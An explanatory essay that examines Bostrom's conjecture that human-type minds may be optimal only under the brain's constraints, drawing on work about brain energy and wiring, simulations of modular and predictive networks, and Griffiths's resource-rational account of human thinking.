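# Are human-type minds optimal only under the limits of the brain? How copying and high-bandwidth links could change the best design for a mind

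## The conjecture and what it claims

A person uses a single brain to talk, add up a bill, find the way home and decide what to do next, and shares thoughts with other people mostly by speaking and writing. This may be a good design for minds in general, or only for minds made of nerve cells inside a skull. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) raised the question in a short passage of *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he wrote that, for all we know, "human-type minds may be optimal only given the constraints of human neurology". A draft of the paper had circulated since May 2001.

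The passage is part of Bostrom's argument against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on leading somewhere good because it has led to minds, language and culture so far. He countered this view with two scenarios. One is a future of joyless work, and the other, "The Mindless Outsourcers", contains the conjecture.

The scenario begins with uploads, hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and artificial intelligence then advance until engineers can isolate modules, parts of a mind that each do one kind of work, and connect one upload's modules to another's. The modules may need training before they can work together. Those that follow a common standard can cooperate with more partners and so produce more, which creates pressure to standardise, and some modules may specialise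 in translating between rival standards. Uploads start to buy services they used to perform themselves, such as arithmetic from a firm and fluent speech from a language module. Eventually they even buy decisions about their private lives from an executive module that scans their goals and manages their assets. An upload could keep these functions, as a hobbyist grows vegetables at home, but more efficient uploads would outcompete it over time.

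Outsourcing might stop at bundles roughly the size of a person, and Bostrom grants this (modules may have to be tailored to one another). He sees no compelling reason to be confident of it, though, because three things would have changed:

1. Engineers could copy modules at will.
2. Parts of different brains could exchange high-bandwidth signals, that is, signals carrying a great deal of information per second.
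3. Designers could build architectures that biological neural networks cannot readily implement.

Under these new conditions, the best designs might lie outside "the human-like mind region", and human-type minds might have no niche left. Single modules, vast colonies of modules, or things about as complex as a person but built on a radically different plan might fill the niches instead.

Bostrom says only that the shift might happen and that nobody has good grounds for ruling it out. He recommends agnosticism about where evolution leads by default. On his account, anyone who is sure that human-type minds will always win, or that they will lose, goes beyond the evidence. This makes the conjecture hard to refute outright, but one can ask which limits shaped which features of the mind and adjust the odds for each feature.

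Bostrom cared about the answer because, if the successful designs had no conscious experience, the result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters morally. This worry requires a further premise about consciousness that the claim about design does not need.

### What makes a mind human-type

Bostrom does not define the phrase. A usable definition has to name features that a design could have or lack, and five of them cover most of what he seems to have in mind:

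- Broad skills come in one package. A person who is good with language and bad at sums cannot sell some of the one and buy the other, except by hiring somebody.
- Attention is narrow. At any moment a person can think deliberately about very little.
- There is one body, which fixes where the mind is, what it perceives and when it ends.
- Memories are private. What somebody has learned stays in that person's head, and other people have to learn it again.
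- Exchange with other minds runs through language, a thin stream of words, and not through direct transfer of whatever goes on inside.

Each of these can change without the others. Two uploads might pool their memories and still keep separate bodies. Specialised modules in a colony might each lack the full set of human faculties and still communicate in something like sentences. An upload that makes a thousand copies of itself is no longer one person in one body, even if every copy thinks exactly as the original did. So the best design might differ from the human mind in one respect and resemble it in the others, and a verdict on "the human mind" as a whole would hide this.

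### The claim as constrained optimisation

A design is optimal only relative to a measure of performance and a set of limits. Let x be a complete design for a mind, f(x) its performance, g(x) the resources it uses (energy, space, wiring, training time), and b the amount of each available. The optimal design is the x that maximizes f(x) while keeping g(x) ≤ b. Bostrom suggests that the best design for the brain's b may not be the best for a computer's.

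Raising b can never lower the best attainable performance. Every design that respected the old limit also respects the new one, so a designer who finds nothing better can keep what was there before. It does not follow that the best design moves. Suppose that performance depends only on w, the amount of wiring, with

f(w) = √w − 0.1w.

More wiring helps, but with diminishing returns, and each unit costs 0.1. The slope of this curve is 1/(2√w) − 0.1, which falls to zero where √w = 5. A designer with no limit at all would therefore choose w = 25 and get a performance of 2.5. A cap on wiring changes the answer only when it is low enough:

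| Cap on wiring | Best amount of wiring | Performance | Gain per extra unit allowed, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 2.1 | 0.067 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.025 |
| 36 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 64 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |

Raising the limit from 9 to 16 changes the best design, but raising it from 36 to 64 does not, because the designer was already leaving 11 units unused. A constraint is binding if it changes which design is best, and the last column, which economists call the shadow price, measures how strongly it binds. Supporting the conjecture therefore requires showing that a data centre has more room, power or bandwidth than a skull, that the limit in question was binding for the brain, and that the brain's design met this limit by compromising the feature one cares about.

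The toy case is too simple in three respects, and each of them matters for minds.

Some limits come from trade-offs rather than hard caps. Halving the penalty for wiring to 0.05 raises the free optimum from 25 to 100, with a performance of 5, even though no cap was in force before or after. Many of what people loosely call the brain's limits may be of this kind. The brain could have evolved to have more of something, but the benefit would not have justified the extra food.

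Performance may also have more than one peak. If a second architecture does not work below 60 units of wiring but has a performance of 4 above that threshold, the step from 36 to 64 matters a great deal, even though the old best design had wiring to spare. Finding slack in the brain therefore does not rule out a binding limit unless there is no better peak further out, and whether there is one is the question in dispute.

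Limits can also overlap. If cooling, too, restricts the design to 9 units, lifting the cap on wiring won't improve the design until the cooling is better.

Bostrom's three changes affect different parts of the optimization problem. Copying reduces the resources needed to give a second mind a skill that a first mind has already learned. Fast links raise the limit on how much two minds, or two parts of minds, can exchange. New architectures add designs to choose from. People also cannot at present hand their thinking over to outside programs, whatever resources they spend, and the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, which quotes Bostrom's outsourcing passage, lists that inability as a separate limit. None of these changes can make the best attainable f(x) worse, but this guarantee covers only f, so it matters a great deal what f measures.

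### What "optimal" leaves open

Bostrom's paper contains three candidates for f, and he moves between them with little warning. They are a module's performance at its task, the economic productivity of an upload that buys in modules, and the number of successors a type of mind leaves, which is the measure that matters in evolution. These measures can easily diverge. Brilliant mathematicians aren't always rich, and rich people don't always have many children. Bostrom points out that couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support, so human dispositions are poorly matched to reproductive success today.

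Among uploads, productivity and reproduction could become closely linked. A copy needs no childhood, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at days or less. If nothing restricts copying, the population grows until average income is too low for frequent copying. An upload that earns slightly more can then pay for more copies, so earning power becomes close to fitness. A law that rationed copies would weaken this link. In his scenario, then, the economically best minds are the ones that will spread, but only if copying is unrestricted.

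The measure can also change while the limits stay fixed. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed improvement to human beings why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed, evolution's standard of success differs from ours, or evolution had no way of reaching the improvement. Trade-offs can change because a resource such as food has become plentiful, which loosens a limit in the sense above, or because life now makes different demands. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, gives an example of different demands. Modern societies reward numeracy and literacy far more than the ancestral environment did, so a brain that took some cortex from smell or landmark navigation and used it for abstract symbols might suit its owner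 better today. That change requires no bigger skull and need not require more energy. If uploads turned out to need a different kind of mind, we would have to check whether that was because they were free of the brain's limits or only because they did different work.

Whether the human mind is optimal also depends on which other designs it is compared with. Bostrom and Sandberg call a design locally optimal if any small change would make it worse, even if some big change would make it better. Their example is the appendix. Removing it would apparently have raised our ancestors' fitness, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection working by small steps may have had no way to get rid of it. An engineer, unlike evolution, can start from the goal and reason backwards. Evolution also lacked some materials that engineers can use. DNA codes for proteins, which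 work in water with fairly weak chemical forces, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could ever have produced high-performance silicon chips.

"Optimal given the constraints of human neurology" may therefore already be too generous. Natural selection gives some reason to think that the human mind is hard to improve by small changes under biological conditions. It gives much less reason to think that no quite different brain, made of the same cells and running on the same food, would do better. In a later line, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's* reproduces, Bostrom describes humans as probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation, one that filled the niche "because we got there first". The first species over a threshold is likely to be only just over it. This argument concerns how able people are more than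 how their minds are organised, since a cleverer species might still have had one body, private memories and a narrow focus of attention. Still, the human plan may never have been the best, even within the brain's limits, so building a better mind on a different plan would not by itself show that those limits were what made the human plan best.

Finally, a design can be the best without ever being built. In Bostrom's scenario, competition drives the shift to more efficient minds. Uploads can check copies against the original, so random copying errors should be negligible, but new combinations of modules would keep producing variants for selection to act on. The older type of mind, he says, could then run out of resources and die out, or it could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of population and wealth keeps shrinking. Strict property rights might secure the milder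 outcome. He also thinks policy could prevent the shift, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the minds we value, but only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A smaller power that tried it would fall behind rivals that did not. Under a singleton, such a policy could keep human-type minds in existence indefinitely even if they were not the most efficient design.

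They could also persist because nobody knows how to build the alternative. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by uploads, which he calls "ems". A reviewer of the book counts among its least certain assumptions that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems. This matters because copying a brain takes much less understanding than redesigning one. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Hanson accepts that the most competitive minds of that era would not be exactly like present ones. He denies that anyone would therefore want to throw out most existing brain modules and start again, since those modules arose by helping our ancestors compete in some earlier setting. This is not a strong argument about which design is best, because a part that served well under the old limits may be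 the wrong part under new ones. It is a much better argument about which designs competition can reach. Bostrom's outsourcers need technology for taking minds apart as well as for copying them. Until minds can be taken apart, competition among uploads can only select among whole human minds and modest variations on them.

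## Energy, wiring and signal speed in the brain

A human brain runs on about 17 watts, a figure that the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta cites in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) from a 2025 paper by Jamadar and colleagues. They put the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 20%, and compare the brain with a large computing cluster that draws about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. Estimates for the brain vary a little. Jacob Cannell uses 10 watts in the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, where he argues that brain hardware is close to its physical optimum, and 20 watts is also a common figure.

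People cite several physical limits to explain why brains are organised as they are: power, the space that wiring takes up, the speed of nerve signals, noise, and the need for the skull to fit through the birth canal. Some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

### What each limit might explain

A brain that runs on 17 watts uses about 350 kilocalories a day, which an animal has to find as food. This is an ongoing need more than a fixed cap, and some species support more neurons than we do. Cannell counts about 250 billion in an elephant and 80 billion in a person.

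Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to the energy that faster signalling would need. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and an average synapse (the contact between two neurons) passes a signal only about once every two seconds. Circuits running at the same tiny voltages as neurons could switch a thousand times faster, so voltage does not explain the slowness. But energy use rises in proportion to the switching rate, and he estimates that a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. His explanation looks fairly firm because it depends on little more than this proportionality.

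Wires fill most of the volume of a brain, as they do in a computer chip. Neuroscientists link this to the brain's layout, with dense clusters of short connections and relatively few long ones. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) recounts the argument of Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens that evolution shortened the wires to save material and time while keeping the circuits working. Brains do not use the least possible wiring, though. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) cites work by Kaiser and Hilgetag, who found that rewiring a biological network could reduce its wiring further, although it could also increase it greatly. Saving wire is therefore clearly only one of the pressures on the layout.

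The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, more than a million times faster. A neuron also needs about 10 milliseconds to add up its inputs and pass on a result. People can recognise what they are looking at in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence. The brain therefore has to do a great deal in parallel. It is less clear whether signal delay also explains the clustering of connections, since clusters would save wiring anyway, and faster fibres have to be thicker and so take up more space.

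Noise arises because a signal in a nerve cell consists of many charged particles, each of which may or may not cross the cell membrane when it should. Suppose that a signal uses N particles and each goes wrong with probability p. Cannell takes the precision of the signal, in bits, to be the information N particles could carry at best minus the entropy of the noise, which comes to approximately

log₂N − ½ log₂(2πe · N · p(1 − p)),

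where e is the base of natural logarithms. At the brain's voltage of about 70 millivolts he puts p at 0.06 or more. With p = 0.06, the factor 2πe · p(1 − p) is close to 1, and the expression shrinks to ½ log₂N. Each extra bit of precision then needs four times as many particles. Five bits take about 1,000 and eight bits about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. Noise thus turns precision into an energy cost, and this could explain why measured synapses hold only about 5 bits each. But Cannell also cites work suggesting that artificial networks need only 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. If so, the brain loses little by its low precision, and the limit may hardly bind at all.

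Birth is the weakest candidate of the five. A common account holds that human babies are born so immature because a more developed head would not fit through the pelvis, while a rival account holds that the mother's energy supply determines when birth happens. Either way, the limit applies to a newborn's head, and much of the human brain's growth happens after birth. The limit may affect the timing of development, but it is hard to see how it would determine the organisation of an adult brain.

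### Putting a price on connections

Imposing a limit on an artificial network and seeing whether a feature of the brain appears is a better test of whether the limit explains that feature than looking for an explanation in a finished brain, where a limit that fits is easy to find.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used simulated evolution to compare networks evolved with and without selection for less wiring. The task was to detect whether there was an object in each half, left and right, of an eight-pixel artificial retina. In one condition, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, though this sum affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

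A standard measure of modularity, Q, is higher when more connections fall inside clusters than expected by chance. The networks' median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the cost, the best network split into a left and a right part to match the task, which never happened in the runs without it. The networks with the cost also did slightly better, with a median of 100% correct against 98%, and adapted faster. When the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", they needed a median of 3 generations to master it, while those without the cost needed 65.

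Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, including some with high connection costs and almost no modules, so modular networks are not simply better. Penalizing connection cost had pushed evolution into a region where good networks were easier to find. They also mention the usual view that the best non-modular design outperforms the best modular one, and that modules help by making the search quicker. A designer with a better way of searching might then have less use for modules.

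An experiment like this can show that a limit is enough to produce a feature, but not that the limit is necessary. Earlier simulations by Kashtan and Alon suggest that modularity does not require a penalty for connections. Their networks became modular without one, as long as the goal kept changing while its sub-problems stayed the same. Clune and colleagues got the most modular networks by combining changing goals with a connection penalty. Modules could therefore persist without tight limits on wiring if minds keep facing old problems in new combinations.

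A cost on connections has made networks more modular in some settings but not in others. Clune and colleagues obtained the effect again with logic tasks and with a cost on the number of connections instead of their length, and another group obtained it when optimising the layout of computer chips. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that the cost also produced hierarchy, which did not evolve without it even on a hierarchical task. An experiment from 1992 found that a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, but a later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce this. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints* concerns evolved "reservoirs", networks used here to predict chaotic systems. The successful ones all stayed within a narrow band of modularity and evolution cut connection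 costs inside that band, so the cost did not set their degree of modularity.

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) reports that networks with no wiring constraint performed the same with modular or "small-world" connections (mostly local, with a few shortcuts) as with an equal number of random ones. The paper's explanation is that such patterns help only when wiring is constrained. On hardware without that constraint, brain-like modules might neither help nor hurt, at least on tasks of this sort.

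### Networks laid out in space

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues gave each unit of a network a position in a virtual space, made distant units harder to connect, and had the network solve a simplified maze. According to Gates Cambridge's *AI system self-organises to resemble brains of complex organisms* (2023), the network developed hubs, which are units with many connections that pass information across the network. Single units also came to respond to more than one thing, such as the goal and the next choice, as many neurons do in complex brains.

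A follow-up from the same group describes the set-up precisely. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, placed 100 units in a box of 5 × 5 × 4 positions. The network saw a goal in one corner of a grid, had to remember it through a delay, and then had to pick whichever of two options lay closer to it. During training, the network minimised

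task error + γ · Σ |w| · d · c,

where w is the strength of a connection, d is the distance it spans, and c measures how easily signals spread between its two ends by every available route. The number γ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In the comparison networks the penalty was γ · Σ |w|, which discourages strong connections wherever they run.

The networks with the spatial penalty ended up more modular. Sheeran and colleagues found the same on a different task, recognizing spoken digits, with spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. (These networks only had to exceed 45% accuracy to count as trained, where guessing gives 5%.) But the comparison networks also grew more modular as they learned. The spatial penalty strengthened this tendency and narrowed the range of modular layouts the networks settled into. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* shows a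 similar pattern. In networks with a distance penalty, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew, while in networks without one it rose somewhat and then peaked.

None of this shows how well an unconstrained network performs a task compared with a constrained one. In the August 2026 preprint *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of network to spot a match to an earlier stimulus among distractors, which is a memory task. One kind had no spatial constraints. In the second, information could enter only through units representing visual cortex and leave only through units representing association cortex. The third had the same restriction and also a pressure to match the real distances between brain regions.

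| Network | Accuracy | Training epochs to stable performance | Predicted human brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial constraints | 92% | 4,019 | No better than chance |
| Restricted entry and exit | 74% | 21,150 | No better than chance |
| Restricted entry and exit, brain distances | 76% | 11,729 | Better than chance |

The brain activity came from scans of people doing a related memory task, and none of the networks had seen it in training. Only networks built on the brain's geometry could predict it, and they did so better than networks with a scrambled geometry. But the unconstrained networks performed the task best by a wide margin. Nearly all the loss in performance came from restricting where information could enter and leave. Once that restriction was in place, the brain's geometry did not measurably reduce performance and made learning faster. This is close to a small-scale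 version of Bostrom's conjecture, since a brain-like layout helped under one brain-like limit, but the networks with neither performed best. However, these results come from a single task with 100-unit networks, and the ranking could change with harder problems.

### Putting a price on activity

The third experiment concerns predictive coding, the theory that the brain suppresses the input it expects and passes on mainly the surprises. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting from any digit and with zero following nine. Each of the 784 units received one pixel. The networks were trained only to save energy, by minimising the average size of each unit's total input, a, which is the sum of the pixel x and the signal p from the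 rest of the network.

The networks learned to cancel the next digit before it arrived, and did so more accurately as the sequence went on. About 17 units per network specialised in prediction and about 552 in signalling errors. When Ali and colleagues disabled the prediction units, the network no longer improved over the sequence, while disabling an equal number of other units made little difference. The same split appeared with colour photographs, although with fewer than two prediction units per network on average.

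The penalty itself trains the network to predict its input, because a = p + x and the penalty is therefore lowest when p = −x. Ali and colleagues concede this, but reply that the penalty did not require separate prediction and error units, which emerged anyway. The reply is fair, but it narrows the finding to the emergence of those separate units.

A tight energy budget does not force every network to use predictive coding, as the comparison networks of Ali and colleagues show. One group minimised only the units' output. It reached very low activity through strong, imprecise inhibition, but it used more energy overall once they counted the energy used in synaptic transmission. Another group, with an added penalty on large weights, could come close to the original networks in energy use, and it also relied on broad inhibition instead of precise predictions.

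Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) extended the idea in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*. They gave a network patches of natural scenes together with signals about the coming eye movement. Under the same kind of energy penalty, it learned to anticipate what each movement would bring into view. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, applied the approach to more realistic neurons. A review, *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, treats prediction more generally as a consequence of coding any sequence efficiently. On that view, the resource being saved need not be metabolic energy. A machine that uses some resource for each bit it sends would also save by leaving out what the receiver can predict.

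### Is brain hardware already near its limit?

If Cannell is right, loosening the brain's limits would change less than one might expect. His argument about energy combines estimates of the least power that the brain's wiring and synapses could use. He takes the minimum energy needed to move a bit along an ordinary wire to be about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. The brain has about a billion metres of fibre in total, so if each fibre carries some 10 bits a second, the wiring needs roughly 1 watt. The brain's roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each operating once every two seconds and using 100,000 charged particles each time, need between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain actually uses 10 to 17 watts, which on these figures is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size.

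He argues that the brain is also about as small and as fast as its energy and cooling allow. Its radius could be 10 to 100 times smaller, but then it would overheat. His evidence on circuits comes mostly from vision, where the brain needs few steps and artificial networks trained on natural images develop early features similar to the brain's. He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts, a 10-centimetre radius and a lifetime's experience, and that AI will become more like the brain as it improves.

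Cannell's estimate for wires is open to challenge because he supports it by showing that it fits the wires engineers now build, which doesn't establish the least energy a wire could use. He accepts that light would be far more efficient over long distances and that superconductors would avoid the energy loss, but he sets both aside as impractical inside a chip. His limit therefore depends partly on a forecast about engineering.

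Cooling limits brains far more than it limits chips, which engineers can cool with heatsinks and fans. By Cannell's figures, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, gives off about a thousand times as much heat per unit of surface as a brain. He overstates the brain's heat per unit of surface because he gives it a surface of 0.01 square metres, about a fifth of that of a one-litre sphere. Even so, a much smaller brain would overheat without better cooling.

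Chirimuuta agrees that brains are efficient but draws a different conclusion. She argues that living tissue uses little energy because it exploits the particular chemistry of its cells, and that digital computers lack this advantage because they work the same way in any material. She therefore expects human-like general intelligence to require something close to living tissue, or else a breakthrough in other hardware. Her argument counts against low-power copies of the brain in silicon, but much less against the designs the conjecture is about, which differ from the brain and use far more power.

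The same problem affects Cannell's conclusion, since the best design for 10 watts need not be the best for 10 kilowatts. In a footnote, he also excludes the multi-step methods people use to discover theories or think about investments, which matter most here. He says the brain's software, by which he means the mind, is still changing quickly through culture and technology, and that the case for inefficiency is quite strong for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Narrow attention, private memories and a reliance on language could all be poor design even if every synapse were perfect.

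### What should change on other hardware

Slowness should be the first of the brain's limits to go. A data centre has the resources to run a mind a thousand times faster. With faster steps, there is less need to finish a thought in a hundred of them, so long chains of serial reasoning become practical. The hardware also has less need to be compact, and the timing of birth no longer matters.

Memory can also be kept separate from computation, but this takes more energy. A brain stores what it has learned in the same synapses that do the computing, so it has to send only the neurons' signals over long distances. A GPU keeps its weights in separate memory. Cannell calculates that fetching the weights of a brain-sized network from a few centimetres away would take 3 kilojoules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps a second, and that the brain's arrangement moves about 10,000 times less data.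 This arrangement may be part of the reason human memories are private, since storage spread through the working tissue has no interface for reading it out. Chips that imitated the brain to save power could also have memories that are hard to read out.

Other features should persist because chips face the same kinds of limits. Moving a bit across a chip takes energy in proportion to the distance, which favours keeping frequent exchanges local. Predicting input and sending only what the prediction missed reduces traffic in any medium, and low precision saves energy in both brains and chips. Distance still causes delay even with fast wires. Cannell notes that a signal travels about 10 centimetres per step in both a brain and a computer, because the computer's signals are faster but its steps are proportionally shorter.

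It is less clear that these constraints will shape the mind as well as the hardware it runs on. Engineers can train a network without penalizing long connections, as with the unconstrained networks in these experiments, and accept the extra wiring and energy use in the hardware. Modules would then appear only if they helped the network learn or adapt to a changing world. Achterberg expects the structure a system needs to depend on where it runs. He told Gates Cambridge that robots with limited power that have to control a body in real time will probably need a structure like ours, while systems on large computing clusters that do very different work need not.

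## Short lives, one brain each, and slow communication

Even a person whose brain had perfect wiring and unlimited energy would die within about a century. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths (2020) derives much of human thinking from limits of this kind. People have little time to learn, they have one brain each, and they cannot copy what is in one brain into another.

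Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, points out that these limits make one another worse. A short life would matter less if people could directly inherit the experience of the dead, and a small brain would matter less if many brains could work as one, but human communication is too slow for either. AI systems partly escape all three limits because engineers can give them more data and processors and copy what one system has learned into another. Griffiths therefore expects these systems to lack some traits that people tend to consider part of intelligence itself.

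### From limits to traits

People have to learn from very little data because their lives are short. Eighty years is only about 700,000 hours, including sleep, and a person cannot wait to see thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one. Griffiths argues that people can learn from so little data only if they start with the right expectations. Researchers in machine learning call these inductive biases, meaning anything other than the data that affects what a learner concludes.

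Bayes' rule shows how much data a correct expectation can save and how much more a wrong one can require. If each observation is twice as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, each one doubles the odds in its favour. A learner who starts at even odds then needs seven observations to pass 100 to 1. One who starts at 16 to 1 in favour needs only three, and one who starts at 16 to 1 against needs eleven.

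Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied the expectations, and compares its role to metalearning, in which a program trains a network to learn quickly. One popular method searches for starting weights θ that minimise

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

where Lₜ is the error on task t, and θ − α∇Lₜ(θ) gives the weights after one learning step of size α on that task. The best θ need not be good at any task, as long as it becomes good after a single step. This search would make little sense if every task came with unlimited data, and engineers can often get more data. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Somebody would have to talk without a break for about 5,000 years to produce that much.

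Lifespan also affects how long a learner should explore. Information is more useful to a learner with more chances left to use it, so people should explore when young and later rely on what works. By the same reasoning, a mind with no fixed lifespan should keep exploring for longer.

The limit on computation explains why people break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions. Griffiths argues that intelligence does not require subgoals, since a system with enough computing power could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found AI programs' play alien because they could not see the goal of some moves, which the programs had chosen for a small expected advantage many steps later.

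He makes the same point with Rubik's cube. Researchers have shown by computer that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but these short solutions have little structure, and he describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work in stages, such as finishing one side first. A short booklet can hold the whole method, which takes more moves but far less memory and computation. The lookup table is partly a figure of speech, because the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and a table with one byte for each would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives. A practical program has to combine smaller tables with search, so it too saves work by reusing partial results.

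Language, teaching and culture are responses to the third limit, slow communication. Teaching gives a learner with little time the best data, and language is the nearest people can get to copying information between brains. Institutions such as scientific journals accumulate what individuals find out. Griffiths models this accumulation on the particle filter, an algorithm that can spread a calculation over many small processors. Each person holds one hypothesis. When new data arrive, the next generation prefers to learn from people whose hypotheses predicted the data well. In a large population, the mix of hypotheses comes to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign, although no one person has done the whole calculation. On his account, AI systems would need language and teaching only if they had to be separate agents without access to one another's contents.

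The three limits cannot be the whole explanation, because all vertebrates share them, as Griffiths acknowledges. A mouse has a shorter life and a smaller brain than a person and cannot copy its memories, but mice have no grammar or written records. The limits make language useful, but they don't explain why only one species has it. A mind that already had language might also keep it for other reasons once the limits were gone.

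### The price of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn the argument about computation into a formula. For a brain B, they define the best mind as

m* = the m in M_B with the highest expected utility over a whole life,

where M_B is the set of minds that this brain could run. Bostrom's conjecture fits easily into this form, with B setting the limits.

For a single decision, they choose among the strategies H_B that the brain can carry out and charge each strategy for the thinking it needs:

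h* = the h in H_B that maximises E[utility of the result] − E[cost of running h].

The formula subtracts what the same time and mental effort could have achieved elsewhere. People do not have to calculate this in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, and that many of these are simple rules of thumb.

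A made-up planning problem shows how the best strategy depends on the price of thinking. A goal is 12 moves away, and each move offers two options. Planning all the way means comparing 2¹² = 4,096 sequences, and it finds the best route, worth 100. Setting one subgoal halfway means comparing 2⁶ = 64 sequences twice, but the subgoal may not lie on the best route, so suppose that the result is worth 96. Three subgoals leave four stretches of three moves, which takes 4 × 2³ = 32 comparisons and gives a route worth 90. If each comparison costs c, the three strategies have these values:

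| Cost c | Plan all the way (100 − 4,096c) | One subgoal (96 − 128c) | Three subgoals (90 − 32c) | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −309.6 | 83.2 | 86.8 | Three subgoals |
| 0.01 | 59.0 | 94.7 | 89.7 | One subgoal |
| 0.0001 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 90.0 | Plan all the way |

As the penalty for each comparison, c, falls, the best planner uses fewer subgoals, as Griffiths's argument implies, and it uses none once c is below about 0.001. But if the goal is 24 moves away and the routes are worth the same as before, planning without subgoals takes almost 17 million comparisons, while one subgoal halfway cuts this to 8,192. Giving up that subgoal is then worthwhile only if c is below about 0.00000024, a threshold more than 4,000 times lower. Making c a thousand times smaller extends full planning by only about ten moves. A faster mind could therefore stop using subgoals on the old problems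 and still need them on harder ones.

People may also decide on very little evidence because thinking takes time. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, discuss guesses such as how long a cake will bake. On average these guesses match the Bayesian answer, but each person seems to consult only one or a few mental samples, which are possibilities that come to mind in proportion to how likely they are to be true. Suppose the evidence gives one of two options a 70% chance of being right. Somebody who follows a single sample will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following the majority of three samples raises this to 61%, and no number of samples can raise it above 70%. If samples take time, many quick decisions can bring more total reward than a few careful ones. Statisticians who sample on computers, where each sample takes little time, draw hundreds or thousands,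 although they also want precise estimates as well as decisions.

### The objection that costs can fit anything

The formula has an obvious weakness, which is that a modeller can observe some behaviour, find a penalty that would make it optimal, and declare it optimal. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), which is sympathetic to the approach, shows how easy this is. If agents choose a simple machine to act for them, a modeller can make them choose a particular one by setting a suitable penalty on the number of internal states a machine has.

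Several commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths made this point. Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that the approach does not restrict which limits a model can assume. A model of decisions may assume limited time, a model of memory limited storage, and a model of language limited effort, which makes it easy to invent explanations after the fact. They preferred to use one constraint everywhere, the amount of information that a system can carry. Davis and Marcus objected that a brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does, so if all of it counts as a limit, the claim that the mind is optimal within its limits means nothing. They also doubted less extreme versions of the claim. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, so people can forget even when their lives depend on remembering. People can also train themselves to remember far more than usual, so ordinary forgetting is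 not an inevitable result of having neurons.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume optimality in order to generate models and do not claim that people are optimal. Modellers have to ground the assumed costs in evidence or test them, and the predictions can fail. For example, when people judge which way most of the dots in a display are moving, they gather more evidence than is optimal under the model. This is a good answer to the charge that the method can never be wrong, but Lieder and Griffiths admit that the difficulty of identifying the real costs still limits the method. Their answer about memory is weaker because it gives the modeller one more thing to adjust. They suggest that evolution may have tuned memory more for navigation and social life than for ten-digit numbers.

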